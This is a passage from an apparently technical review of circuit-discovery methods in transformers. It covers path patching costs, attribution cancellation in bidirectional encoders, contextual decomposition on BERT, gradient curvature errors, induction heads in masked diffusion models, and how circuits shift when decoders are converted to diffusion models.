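An encoder has edges in both directions whatever the order, so this obstacle disappears. Researchers could pool the two versions, but doing so could mix information that moves left in one sentence with information that moves right in the other. A researcher interested in direction would still need to score the two orders separately.

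### A position check on Pythia models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a June 2026 study, gives some evidence that ignoring positions may do less harm than Haklay and colleagues' figures suggest. It tests five Pythia decoders, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a token from earlier in the input. Each prompt consists of five random tokens, a target, ten distractors and the first five tokens again, after which the model should produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five tokens with other random ones.

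The study's main circuits make one decision per edge for all positions. To check what this missed, the researchers recomputed the attribution scores separately at each position and found three patterns:

- Between 64% and 74% of the total absolute attribution was at the prediction position, depending on the model.
- Adding the scores with their signs lost 7% to 13% of the absolute total to cancellation.
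- Attribution was exactly zero at the 17 positions before the repeated tokens, because the two prompts are identical up to that point.

They also compared circuits for rare and common tokens. The distribution of attribution over positions differed slightly more between circuits for different frequency ranges than between repeated runs on the same range. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions, was only 0.002 to 0.006 lower.

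The 7% to 13% for Pythia isn't directly comparable with the 17.1% that Haklay and colleagues found. The first is the share of total attribution that cancels, and the second is the share of top-ranked edges that change. A small loss of attribution can reorder edges with similar scores.

The experiments also differ in how many positions could carry a difference between the two runs, with only five in the Pythia prompts but nearly all in the indirect object task. An encoder given the Pythia prompts could have nonzero attribution at all positions after its first attention layer, so the experiments' figures are a poor guide to how much attribution would cancel there.

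The concentration of attribution at the prediction position may carry over better. If an encoder's output comes from a single [MASK], the last layer's heads matter only at that position, so a large share of the attribution could fall there too. But a score at [MASK] shows only where a head wrote its output, not whether the information came from the left or the right.

### When leftward and rightward effects cancel

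Suppose an encoder reads "Ada [MASK] Eva" and must fill the gap with a name. The measure *M* is the logit of "Ada" minus the logit of "Eva". A copying head in the last layer writes at [MASK] and gives half its attention to each name. An attention weight of 1/2 raises a name's logit by 2, so the head's effects on the two names cancel in *M*. Other components add 3 to *M*, so *M* is 3 on the clean input.

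In the corrupted input, "Tom" replaces "Ada" and "Sam" replaces "Eva", and we assume that the new names attract the same attention. Replacing the head's values then has these effects:

| Replaced value | Change in "Ada" | Change in "Eva" | Change in *M* | New *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left name only | −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Right name only | 0 | −2 | +2 | 5 |
| Both names | −2 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

A position-agnostic graph scores the edge from this head to the output as 0, so the head would probably drop out of the circuit. Scoring each position separately doesn't help, because both messages arrive at [MASK] and still cancel there. The rightward effect of −2 and the leftward effect of +2 appear only on the attention edges.

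Key edges complicate the measurement because changing one token's key also changes the attention to other tokens. Suppose the corrupted input has a comma in place of "Ada", and the comma's key reduces the attention to the left token from 1/2 to 1/5. The softmax raises the attention to "Eva" from 1/2 to 4/5. If only the left key changes and both values stay clean, the logit of "Ada" falls by 1.2 and that of "Eva" rises by 1.2, so *M* falls by 2.4. Half of this effect comes through the token on the right, although the patch was on the left. Researchers should therefore report key and value effects separately.

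A decoder could show the same kind of cancellation between two names to the left of its last token. The causal mask rules out only cancellation between opposite directions.

### What an encoder experiment would have to measure

Whether an encoder circuit needs to record token positions depends on what a researcher wants to claim. A circuit without positions can support a claim about which heads a task needs if large effects don't cancel, but even a highly faithful one can't support a claim that a head copies from the left.

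To find out how often direction matters, a researcher would need the score of every attention edge, for all pairs of positions. For each head's value edges, let *R* be the sum of the rightward scores (*s* < *t*) and *L* the sum of the leftward ones (*s* > *t*). The share that cancels between the two directions is

1 − |*L* + *R*| / (|*L*| + |*R*|)

The share that cancels is 1 − 0/4 = 1 for the copying head above. For a head with *L* = 1 and *R* = 3, it is 0, because both directions push the output the same way. A position-agnostic circuit would keep that head but still wouldn't show that it reads from both sides, so the researcher has to report *L* and *R* as well as the share that cancels.

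Some inputs should have the evidence to the left of [MASK], some to the right, and some on both sides. Otherwise, a head that can read in either direction might appear to read in only one. The researcher would also need a control like Haklay and colleagues', since almost 4% of their top edges changed between subsets of the data even when the ranking method stayed the same.

The largest estimates then need checking with real patches, because gradient estimates can be inaccurate for large changes. In the example, this means replacing the left value, the right value and both together, as in the table. For heads after the first layer, the researcher should also change one input token at a time, because the residual stream at "Eva" may already contain information about "Ada".

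## Can the larger number of paths be searched?

An encoder has far more paths than a decoder of the same size, but path patching searches them one step at a time. The researcher tests senders against one group of receivers, keeps the senders with a large effect, and makes those the next receivers. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of edges, not the number of complete paths.

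### The cost of working backwards

In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the first two runs store activations, and every sender can use them. The researcher repeats only the third and fourth runs for each new sender. For a model with 144 heads and one group of receivers, that makes

2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs for each pair of inputs

if each sender covers all token positions at once. Testing each head separately at each of *T* positions takes 2 + 288*T* runs, which is 4,322 for 15 tokens and 36,866 for 128. (These counts are arithmetic on the algorithm's steps, not published measurements. When the receiver is the final stream, the third run already gives the output, so about half as many runs are enough.)

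An encoder with 12 layers and 20 tokens has about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ position sequences, but one step of the trace takes only 5,762 runs. The same formula applies to a decoder, except that researchers can skip the positions before the first changed token.

Later steps need fewer runs because only heads in earlier layers can be senders. In a trace like MiniLM's, the output has 144 possible senders, the heads in layer 10 have 120, and the Matching Heads have at most 96. With one receiver group per step, the whole trace takes about 720 runs per pair, or 1.4 million for 2,000 pairs. Testing every connection between two heads, and from each head to the output, would take only about 57,000 runs per pair at component level.

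An exhaustive search becomes impractical when the graph separates positions. At two runs per edge, the 8.9 million edges of a 128-token encoder would take almost 18 million runs per pair, compared with 13 million for the decoder. Working backwards avoids most of these runs because the researcher drops weak senders early and never examines what feeds into them.

### Influence patterns in BERT

Before path patching existed, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, used gradients to search for complete routes through BERT. (This is a different Lu from the MiniLM study.) They measured a route's influence by multiplying the derivatives along it. If a one-unit change at node A changes node B by 2, and a one-unit change at B changes the output by 3, the route through both has an influence of 6. They averaged this product over points between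 a baseline of [MASK] tokens and the real input.

A pattern is a list of nodes, and its influence is the total influence of all routes that pass through those nodes in order. This allows a layer-by-layer search, which Lu, Wang and colleagues call guided pattern refinement. The search starts at one word's embedding and, for every token position in the next layer, computes the combined influence of all routes from the word through that position to the output. It keeps the position with the largest influence and moves on to the next layer. If the model is predicting a hidden word, the position in the last layer has to be [MASK].

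With 20 tokens to choose from at each of ten layers, the search scores 200 candidates instead of 20¹⁰ (about 10¹³) routes. A second pass then identifies which attention head carried the influence at each step, or whether it went through the skip connection, which passes the stream forward unchanged. On one GPU, the search took about half a minute per sentence for grammar tasks and about a minute for sentiment.

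No step of the search assumes a causal mask, since every position is a candidate in every layer. But the search is greedy, so it can discard a route that starts weakly and becomes important later. Lu, Wang and colleagues compared the refined patterns for 100 words with 1,000 random alternatives each, and the refined patterns were more influential than practically all of them. Beating 1,000 random routes out of 10¹³ is easy, so this doesn't show that the search found the best route.

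They also reduced BERT to the nodes in the patterns and measured how often it still gave the right answer:

| Nodes kept | Verb agreement across an object clause | Number of a reflexive pronoun | Gender of a reflexive pronoun | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined patterns, positions only | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Refined patterns, with heads chosen | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Positions linked by the strongest attention | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
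| Random positions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Full model | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Routes chosen by attention weight did barely better than random ones, which supports the warnings against inferring routes from an attention map. The refined positions preserved accuracy, but on pronoun gender the reduced model scored 0.99 and the full model 0.73, so the circuit wasn't reproducing the model's behaviour. Choosing heads as well as positions lowered accuracy by up to 44 points across the seven tasks (from 1.00 to 0.56 on one agreement task), so finding the positions was much easier than finding the components.

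Lu, Wang and colleagues report high values for concentration, the share of a word's influence that one pattern holds. They also found that a significant portion of the information flow goes through skip connections instead of heads. That could make the search easier than the route count suggests, because a signal that stays at one position for several layers leaves fewer moves between positions to find. However, the agreement sentences don't fully test an encoder. In "the author that the guard likes [MASK] young", the subject is to the left of [MASK], so a route that moves only rightward can connect them.

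### Splitting activations instead of patching them

*Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024) compares path patching on BERT with contextual decomposition, which needs less computation. Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant part *β*, which comes from the sender under study, and an irrelevant part *γ*. At the sender, *γ* starts as the average output and *β* as the remainder. If a head's output is (3, 1) and its average is (1, 1), then *β* = (2, 0).

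Fixed rules carry the two parts forward separately, and they always add up to the real activation. A matrix multiplies each part. For a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the rule is

relevant output = ½ [ReLU(*β*) + ReLU(*β* + *γ*) − ReLU(*γ*)]

With *β* = 2 and *γ* = −1, the output is 1, and the rule splits it into a relevant part of 1.5 and an irrelevant part of −0.5. Removing *β* would change the output by only 1, so the relevant part is not the same as a patching effect.

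The sender's score is the average absolute size of the relevant part when it reaches the receivers. Computing the score takes one pass per sender, while path patching takes two, which explains the claimed twofold speed-up.

This version keeps the attention weights fixed and splits only the values. It would therefore miss the main connection in "Ada Byron met Ada", where the previous-token head acts on the induction head's key. Part of the saving comes from leaving out effects on the attention weights, which path patching can measure.

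Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to read the primary Gleason score, a grade for prostate cancer, from pathology reports averaging 471 tokens. They treated each head at each position as a separate node, which gives about 68,000 nodes for an average report. Both methods worked backwards from the output and kept six nodes at each level.

| | Contextual decomposition | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
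| Average time per level (h:min:s) | 1:52:20 | 3:37:26 |
| Nodes in the circuit | 30 | 18 |
| Faithfulness | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Faithfulness of random circuits of the same size | 1.26% | 1.08% |

The measured speed-up is 1.94. Faithfulness here is the circuit's score for the correct class divided by the full model's, averaged over 200 reports, and it is below 0.5 for both circuits. The difference in faithfulness between them is less informative than the speed-up, because the decomposition circuit has 12 more nodes.

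According to the path patching column, a position-by-position search of an encoder on long, ordinary documents can finish in under four hours per level. If those times are for a single report, a complete study takes far longer, because Hsu and colleagues built their final circuit from 20 reports.

The circuit may also move information leftward. Heads in layers 10 and 11 attended mostly to punctuation and words such as "grade" and "score", and heads that attended to the digits appeared only in layers 7 to 9. In "gleason grade 3 + 4 = 7", information from the digits may first move left to "grade", where later heads read it, but Hsu and colleagues didn't test this.

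The BERT experiment is in the first version of the paper, from July 2024. The main text of the later version, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), replaces it with three tasks on decoders. The reported reduction from hours to seconds in that version is relative to ACDC, an automated method that patches edges one by one, and the timed runs don't separate positions. The causal mask is optional in the method's attention equations, so the method runs on both encoders and decoders. It splits attention scores as well as values, but counts a score as relevant only if it comes from the relevant parts of both the query and the key, so if a sender changes only the key, its effect on attention counts as irrelevant.

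### Isolating one complete path

Path patching can show that head A affects the output through head B, but after B the change can spread by any route. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate the effect of a single path from the embeddings to the output. If the path runs from *a* through *b* to later components, they first remove *a*'s message and then compute how *b*'s message changes:

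Δ*a* = −*f*<sub>a</sub>(*x*<sub>a</sub>)

Δ*b* = *f*<sub>b</sub>(*x*<sub>b</sub> + Δ*a*) − *f*<sub>b</sub>(*x*<sub>b</sub>)

Suppose *b* squares its input, which is 3, and 2 of that came from *a*. Removing that part leaves 1, so Δ*b* = 1² − 3² = −8. Only the next component on the path receives this change, and the rest of the model keeps its original values. If the path's contribution is replaced instead of removed, Δ*a* is *a*'s output on the corrupted input minus its output on the clean input.

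The search runs backwards from the output and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path has no larger effect than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail when effects cancel. For example, if two paths with effects of 3 and −3 share the same ending, that ending may score close to 0, and the search then drops both paths.

A threshold of 10⁻⁴ recovered 97.5% of the heads and 47.6% of the edges in the known circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. On a benchmark that measures the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the model's, the version with corrupted inputs scored 0.02, as good as patching each edge. On Qwen2.5 it scored 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 scored by random circuits.

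Brunello and colleagues report no runtimes, so any time saved is unmeasured. Evaluating one path takes little compute because only the components on it have to run again, but they found that the total computation grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and they consider the current implementation unsuitable for much larger models. Neither the path formula nor the threshold relies on a causal mask. In a version that tracks positions, the list of possible predecessors would grow, because a head writing at position 3 of 15 could have read any of the 15 tokens instead of only the first three. The encoder's extra routes affect this search more than ordinary backward patching, because the search can extend the same edge again as part of many different paths.

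### Pruning heads before patching

The other way to save runs is to start with fewer heads. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) prunes a model first and applies path patching only to what remains. It combines two sets of heads. An existing pruning method, FLAP, selects one set using the size of the weights and activations. *APP*'s own variant of FLAP selects the other by multiplying the weights by the difference between clean and corrupted activations, so it favours heads that respond to the feature under study.

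Pruning removed an average of 56% of the heads across four decoders and five tasks. It cut the time for path patching by 59.63% to 93.27%, and the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 2.45 to 14.87. The savings can exceed 56% because pruning removes both senders and receivers, so keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs of heads.

The shortcut also loses part of the circuit. Averaged over the five tasks, the accelerated search found about 64% of the heads that full path patching found. Its circuits restored 70.42% of the models' performance on average, compared with 76.00% for full path patching. Path patching can't recover a head once pruning has removed it. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Large, pruning left only 53% of the heads in the reference circuit.

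The method's formulas don't require a causal mask, but comparing clean and corrupted activations may work less well without one. After an encoder's first attention layer, the two runs can differ at every position, even in heads that don't contribute to the task. More heads might then look relevant, which would reduce the savings. Andersen and colleagues tested only decoders, so their measured savings can't be used as estimates for BERT.

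### Why gradients can rank edges wrongly

Gradient estimates take even less compute, because one backward pass can score many edges. But they approximate the model's response to a patch as linear. Suppose the measure is *M* = 6*a* + *b*², where *a* and *b* are the outputs of components A and B. Patching A raises *a* by 1, and patching B raises *b* from 1 to 3. The gradient estimates are 6 for A and 2 × 2 = 4 for B, but the true effects are 6 and 3² − 1² = 8, so the estimates rank A above B even though B has the larger effect.

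Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the expansion:

effect ≈ ∇*M* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

Here *δ* is the change in the activation and *H* holds the second derivatives of *M*, which describe how the gradient changes. For B the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct 8. Computing it takes two backward passes per head instead of one.

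Most of the missing curvature comes from the network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, head 4.11 ranks 7th by actual patching but 27th by its gradient estimate, which is too small by a factor of 4.4. Keeping only the top 20 heads by gradient estimate would have excluded it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

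The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest effects, relative to the range of the true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

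A single second-order correction step made the Pythia estimates much worse because the activations changed too much for one step. Splitting the change into five steps helped but required ten backward passes per head. On factual recall in Llama, even five steps removed less than a tenth of the error. To save compute, Zhang and Wang correct only the heads where the second-order term is large relative to the original estimate. On GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

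Zhang and Wang tested estimates for heads and neurons in decoders, but not for edges. An edge's estimate also multiplies a change by a gradient, so curvature after the receiver can distort it too. Position-aware attribution also uses the gradient to approximate everything after the patched head, where Zhang and Wang found most of the error. In an encoder, a patched signal can spread to every position and pass through attention there before it reaches the output. This might add curvature, but they didn't measure it.

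### The missing comparison

None of these papers compares matched models with and without a causal mask. The influence patterns and the pathology circuit come only from BERT, while the tests of path isolation, pruning and gradient correction used only decoders. The speed-ups are differences between search methods on the same model, so they don't measure how much extra work an encoder requires.

A direct test could use pairs like the 12-layer encoders and decoders that Saponati and colleagues trained on the same data. Researchers would give both models the same task, treat each token position separately, and count the runs each search needs to reach the same faithfulness. The inputs should include changes at early and late tokens, because the decoder's advantage depends on where the change is. Testing a random sample of the discarded edges with real patches would show whether the lower-compute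 search missed more in the encoder than in the decoder.

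## Do induction heads form when the mask is removed?

Induction heads form without a causal mask, at least in small models, and they can find a match on either side of the current position. The evidence comes from a July 2026 study that trained decoders and bidirectional models with the same architecture, which had two or three attention layers and no MLPs.

Removing the mask and changing nothing else would have made next-word prediction trivial, because attention would run both ways. The bidirectional versions were therefore trained as masked diffusion models, the same broad type as LLaDA and Dream. These models resemble masked language models but are not BERT.

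### How masked diffusion differs from BERT's training

During training, a masked diffusion model sees text in which a random share *t* of the tokens has been replaced by a mask symbol, written [M] here. It predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, give the loss for a common version as

loss = average over texts and *t* of (1/*t*) × Σ −log *p*(hidden token | visible tokens)

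About *tN* of a text's *N* tokens are hidden, so dividing by *t* gives light and heavy masking the same total weight. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) shows that an objective of this kind is a weighted average of ordinary masked-language-modelling losses. The two kinds of model are close enough that *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) turns pretrained masked language models into text generators.

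For induction, the main difference between BERT and a diffusion model is the masking rate. BERT trains with 15% of positions selected, while a diffusion model trains with anything from a few tokens hidden to nearly all of them. If 15% of tokens are hidden independently, both neighbours of a hidden token are visible 72% of the time. At 50%, both are visible 25% of the time and exactly one is visible 50% of the time. A diffusion model should therefore gain more than BERT from heads that work from one neighbour alone.

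### The circuit on one repeated window

Suppose a sequence of random tokens contains the window W X A Y R, and the same window occurs again with its middle token hidden:

W X A Y R … W X [M] Y R

The model should predict A. In layer 0, a previous-token head writes each position's left neighbour into the residual stream there, and a next-token head writes the right neighbour. (A next-token head attends one position to the right, which a causal mask would forbid.) After layer 0, the two positions that matter hold this information:

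| Position | Own token | Written by the previous-token head | Written by the next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A | X | Y |
| Hidden token | [M] | X | Y |

In layer 1, one kind of induction head matches tokens by their left neighbours. Its query at [M] and its key at A both contain X, so it attends from [M] to A. Another kind matches tokens by their right neighbours, and attends to A because Y follows both A and [M]. Both kinds then copy A into the prediction at [M].

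Neither comparison depends on which window comes first, so the same heads find the complete window in the same way if it is to the right of the hidden token.

### Why the query needs its own earlier head

In the decoder's circuit, the query comes straight from a visible token, so only the key needs an earlier head's output. In the encoder, the embedding of [M] is the same at every hidden position, so it can't indicate which context to look for. The layer-0 heads have to write that context at [M] before an induction head can build a useful query. The encoder's circuit therefore needs Q-composition at [M] as well as K-composition at the source. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a decoder needs two layers because the answer and the repeated token initially share no information. Two layers are also enough in the encoder, since one layer-0 head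 can write at both positions.

To check this in the models' weights, the researchers split the attention score from [M] to the source into terms, each pairing one part of the query with one part of the key. The parts were the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of the layer-0 heads. In every induction head they selected, across six diffusion models, the largest term had the same layer-0 pathway supplying both the query and the key. That term was between 2.7 and 8.3, and every other term was below 2.4. Before the softmax normalizes the row, a term of 2.7 multiplies a token's weight by about 15, and one of 8.3 by about 4,000.

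This matching could also help explain why Saponati and colleagues found more symmetric query-key matrices in encoders. Suppose one feature, *c*, holds the current token and another, *p*, holds the previous one. A decoder's induction head compares the query's *c* with the key's *p*, so its matrix has a single entry off the diagonal and a symmetry score of 0. A diffusion model's head compares the query's *p* with the key's *p*, so the entry is on the diagonal and the score is 1. The diffusion study didn't measure symmetry, so this link is an inference from the circuit.

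With symmetric matching, [M] matches itself as strongly as it matches A, because the stream at [M] supplies both a query and a key that contain X. The decoder's circuit mostly avoids this problem. If both matches score 5 and 20 other tokens score 0, the head gives 47% of its attention to A and wastes the same share on [M]. A key term that lowers the score of [M] by 3 would raise the share for A to 84%.

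### What the heads copy

To test whether an induction head copies tokens, the researchers traced a token through the head's OV matrices to the output. In a random sample of 26 vocabulary entries, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit at [M].

Over the full vocabulary, the head ranked the copied token first for about one source token in five, which is far above chance for a large vocabulary. This result is for one representative head. The model's prediction combines the outputs of several heads by adding them, so a token that ranks second or third in each can still rank first overall.

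### Comparing the diffusion models with decoders

The researchers measured induction with a score in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. These are the results for the two-layer models:

| Model and condition | Induction score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model, source before the hidden token | 4.13 |
| Diffusion model, source after the hidden token | 4.07 |
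| Diffusion model, context visible on both sides | 4.39 |
| Diffusion model, only left context visible | 2.23 |
| Decoder | 3.46 |

The first two scores show that the diffusion model copies almost equally well in both directions. The last three compare it with the decoder: it is 0.93 nats ahead with context on both sides, but 1.23 nats behind with only the left context. Its advantage comes from having more context, since its left-to-right mechanism is weaker than the decoder's.

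The circuit suggests two reasons for that weakness. When the right neighbour is hidden, the heads that match right neighbours have nothing to match. The remaining heads also depend on a layer-0 head to build the query, while the decoder's query comes directly from an embedding. Training may contribute too, because every example trains a decoder to predict from the left.

Even in a model where every token can attend to every other, the induction circuit depends mostly on the tokens near the hidden answer, although the source can be far away on either side. Hiding up to 90% of the tokens while keeping the two on each side of the hidden answer visible raised the score slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71. Hiding the nearby tokens instead lowered it to about 0.5.

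### A signal that every position can rebuild

The same models also compute the share of tokens that are hidden, which depends on the whole sequence and isn't given to them as input. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict this share from the residual stream at a single position. The probe explained none of the variance at the embeddings, but 82% to 91% after layer 0, at both hidden and visible positions. A causal mask would limit each position to counting the hidden tokens on its left.

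The models also use this information. Masking more tokens far from the answer, while keeping the nearby context the same, raised the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. The researchers then used a form of activation patching, taking the part of the layer-0 stream that encodes the masking rate from a heavily masked input and inserting it at the predicted position of a lightly masked one. This recovered about 40% of the rise in entropy on average, with a range of 13% to 88% across the six models. A random change of the same size had little effect.

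They expected only partial recovery, because later heads can read the true masking rate from all the positions that still hold it. This makes patching difficult without a causal mask, because when a model stores the same fact at every position, changing one copy understates how much the model relies on it. A researcher has to patch all the copies, or freeze the later heads and measure only the direct route.

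### Which differences come from the mask

The study holds the architecture fixed, so BERT's normalisation and other design differences can't explain its results. But it changes the attention mask and the training objective together. The circuit suggests how much each contributes to the results.

Next-token heads and matches to the right require attention to later tokens, so they are possible only without a causal mask. Q-composition, however, is necessary because [M] hides the token that would otherwise supply the query. This would also be true in a causally masked model that had to fill in [M] from its left context. Such a model should develop Q-composition and previous-token heads, but no next-token heads.

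Nobody appears to have trained that model and traced its induction circuit, but the mask and the objective can be separated. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) describes masked diffusion as equivalent to predicting tokens one at a time in a random order, which a causal decoder can do if it receives the tokens in that order. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) trains a diffusion model with causal attention by shuffling the tokens so that the visible ones come first. Each token keeps its original position embedding, so a hidden token can still find the token to its right. This setup would allow next-token heads, so a researcher could test whether they form under a causal mask when text order no longer determines which tokens can attend to which.

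*PreDiff-LM* (2026) converts decoders into diffusion models and tests a change in attention pattern against a matched control. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 34.1 to 28.7 when attention stayed causal within the prompt but became two-way in the text to be generated. The attention pattern therefore affects performance by itself, but perplexity doesn't show which circuits changed.

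There is also theoretical evidence that previous-token heads can form without a causal mask. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses how a single attention layer learns to attend one position to the left, and it omits the mask because the task doesn't need it. The training data reward exactly this behaviour, though, so the paper doesn't show that language modelling would produce such a head.

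### What path patching could add

The researchers found the circuit by mean ablation and weight analysis, not path patching. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs. Like activation patching, it doesn't show which later head uses that output. The weight analysis provides part of this information by showing which layer-0 outputs an induction head can match.

Path patching could test each connection on real inputs. A researcher would change the X in one of the two windows, take the previous-token head as the sender and patch into the induction head's query or key. If each layer-0 head attends almost only to its neighbour, the circuit predicts these results:

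| Receiver | X changed next to the source | X changed next to [M] |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head's key at the source | Attention to A falls | No effect |
| Induction head's query at [M] | No effect | Attention to A falls |

In the decoder example, patching the previous-token head into the query had no effect, so an effect on that path would be direct evidence of Q-composition. A graph without token positions could show both connections if it separates queries from keys, but it could not show whether the source was to the left or right of [M].

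The two kinds of induction head can also substitute for each other, so their measured effects may not add up. Suppose each kind adds 5 to the logit of A, and 1,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. With both kinds working, A has a probability of 96%. Blocking either one lowers it to 13%, which reduces the log probability by 2.0 nats, and blocking both reduces it by 6.9 nats. The separate losses total only 4.0 nats, so adding them underestimates the combined effect. Measured in logits, the effects do add up, because blocking either kind lowers the logit of A by 5 and blocking both lowers it by 10.

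The researcher could separate the effects of the left and right neighbours by using a prompt in which they point to different tokens. If X P appears in one place and Q Y in another, then at X [M] Y the left-matching heads should favour P and the right-matching heads should favour Q. Patching the two layer-0 heads into the queries one at a time would show how much each side contributes.

Ablation results also depend on the replacement value. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, notes that a circuit's faithfulness depends on whether researchers replace the rest of the model with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and that this choice can even reverse the ranking of methods. The ablation results and the weights agree, which makes the induction circuit more credible, but the models are small and the repeated sequences are random tokens. Large models with MLPs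 may solve the same problem differently.

### Retraining a decoder as a diffusion model

Another way to study the missing mask is to convert a trained decoder. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two decoders with their converted versions: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. These models have billions of parameters and ordinary MLPs.

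The conversion keeps a feature of the decoder that matters for induction. Ye and colleagues explain that in Dream, the vector at position *i* still predicts the token at position *i* + 1, even when that token is hidden. *TESS 2* (2025) reports that DiffuLLaMA uses the same shift. In "Ada Byron met Ada [M]", Dream therefore predicts the hidden token from the position of the second "Ada", which is visible, so the old induction circuit can still build its query from that token's embedding. Q-composition is necessary only if the token before the gap is hidden too, so one shouldn't expect a converted model to replace its induction heads with the ones found in the small diffusion models.

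Kong and colleagues used versions of the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks and added two others:

- **Countdown:** the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) = 24.
- **Semantic infilling:** the model has to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, using the words on both sides.

In the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks, the evidence comes before the answer. In Countdown, the whole equation must match the target, and in infilling, the missing text must fit the text on both sides. For each pair of models and each task, Kong and colleagues selected 500 examples that both models answered correctly.

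They ranked edges with a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which reduces the error from curvature. In the earlier example with components A and B, it would give the correct effect of 8 for B instead of 4.

For each model, Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 edges with the highest absolute scores. That is about 0.06% of the roughly 1.6 million edges in LLaMA-2-7B, by the component count used earlier, and they don't claim that it's a complete circuit. They compared the two sets by Jaccard overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either set. They also averaged the layer numbers, weighted by attribution, to find how deep in the model the computation takes place.

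| Pair | Task | Overlap | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Average layer, decoder | Average layer, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Dream | Indirect object | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen and Dream | Greater-Than | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen and Dream | Countdown | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen and Dream | Infilling | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Indirect object | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
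| LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Greater-Than | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Countdown | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Infilling | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the overlap. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from LLaMA-2 would share fewer than one on average, so some structure remains even in the lowest row.

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps more of the decoder's mechanisms when the evidence comes first, and reorganises them more when the answer must satisfy constraints on the whole text. The depth figures support this, since the computation moves about ten layers earlier on Countdown and infilling in both model pairs, but slightly later on the indirect object task. The edge overlap supports it less clearly, because Qwen and Dream share more edges on infilling than on the indirect object task.

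### What survived the retraining

On the indirect object task, ablating the shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. The inherited edges therefore still matter, although part of the difference may be because edges that rank highly in both models tend to be stronger than those that rank highly in only one.

The LLaMA pair shows some of what was inherited. In both models, heads 26.21 and 23.20 have high-ranking edges directly to the output. Kong and colleagues projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and found that 26.21 aligns with "Marian" and 23.20 with "Sarah" in both models. An edge from head 5.15 to the key input of head 6.30 also ranks among the top 30 in both. Induction circuits use this kind of connection, but it alone doesn't prove that 6.30 is an induction head, and Kong and colleagues didn't test for induction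 heads.

The published lists of top edges raise a problem, however. The table shows how many edges appear in both models' top 30:

| Pair | Indirect object | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Dream | 3 | 12 |
| LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | 20 | 3 |

The LLaMA pair fits the conclusion that the indirect object circuit survives and the Countdown circuit doesn't, but the Qwen pair shows the opposite. These counts also conflict with the reported overlaps. If Qwen and Dream share 12 of their top 30 edges on Countdown, their overlap at 50 edges must be at least 12/88, or 0.14. Kong and colleagues report a maximum of 0.041 for sets of 50 to 1,000 edges. The lists may come from a different ranking, but until this is resolved, the exact overlap figures deserve little weight.

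The choice of corrupted input also changes the overlap. When Kong and colleagues swapped the roles of the two names instead of using their standard corruption, the indirect object overlap at 1,000 edges was 0.390. The diffusion model still showed no shift to earlier layers.

### How secure is the shift to earlier layers?

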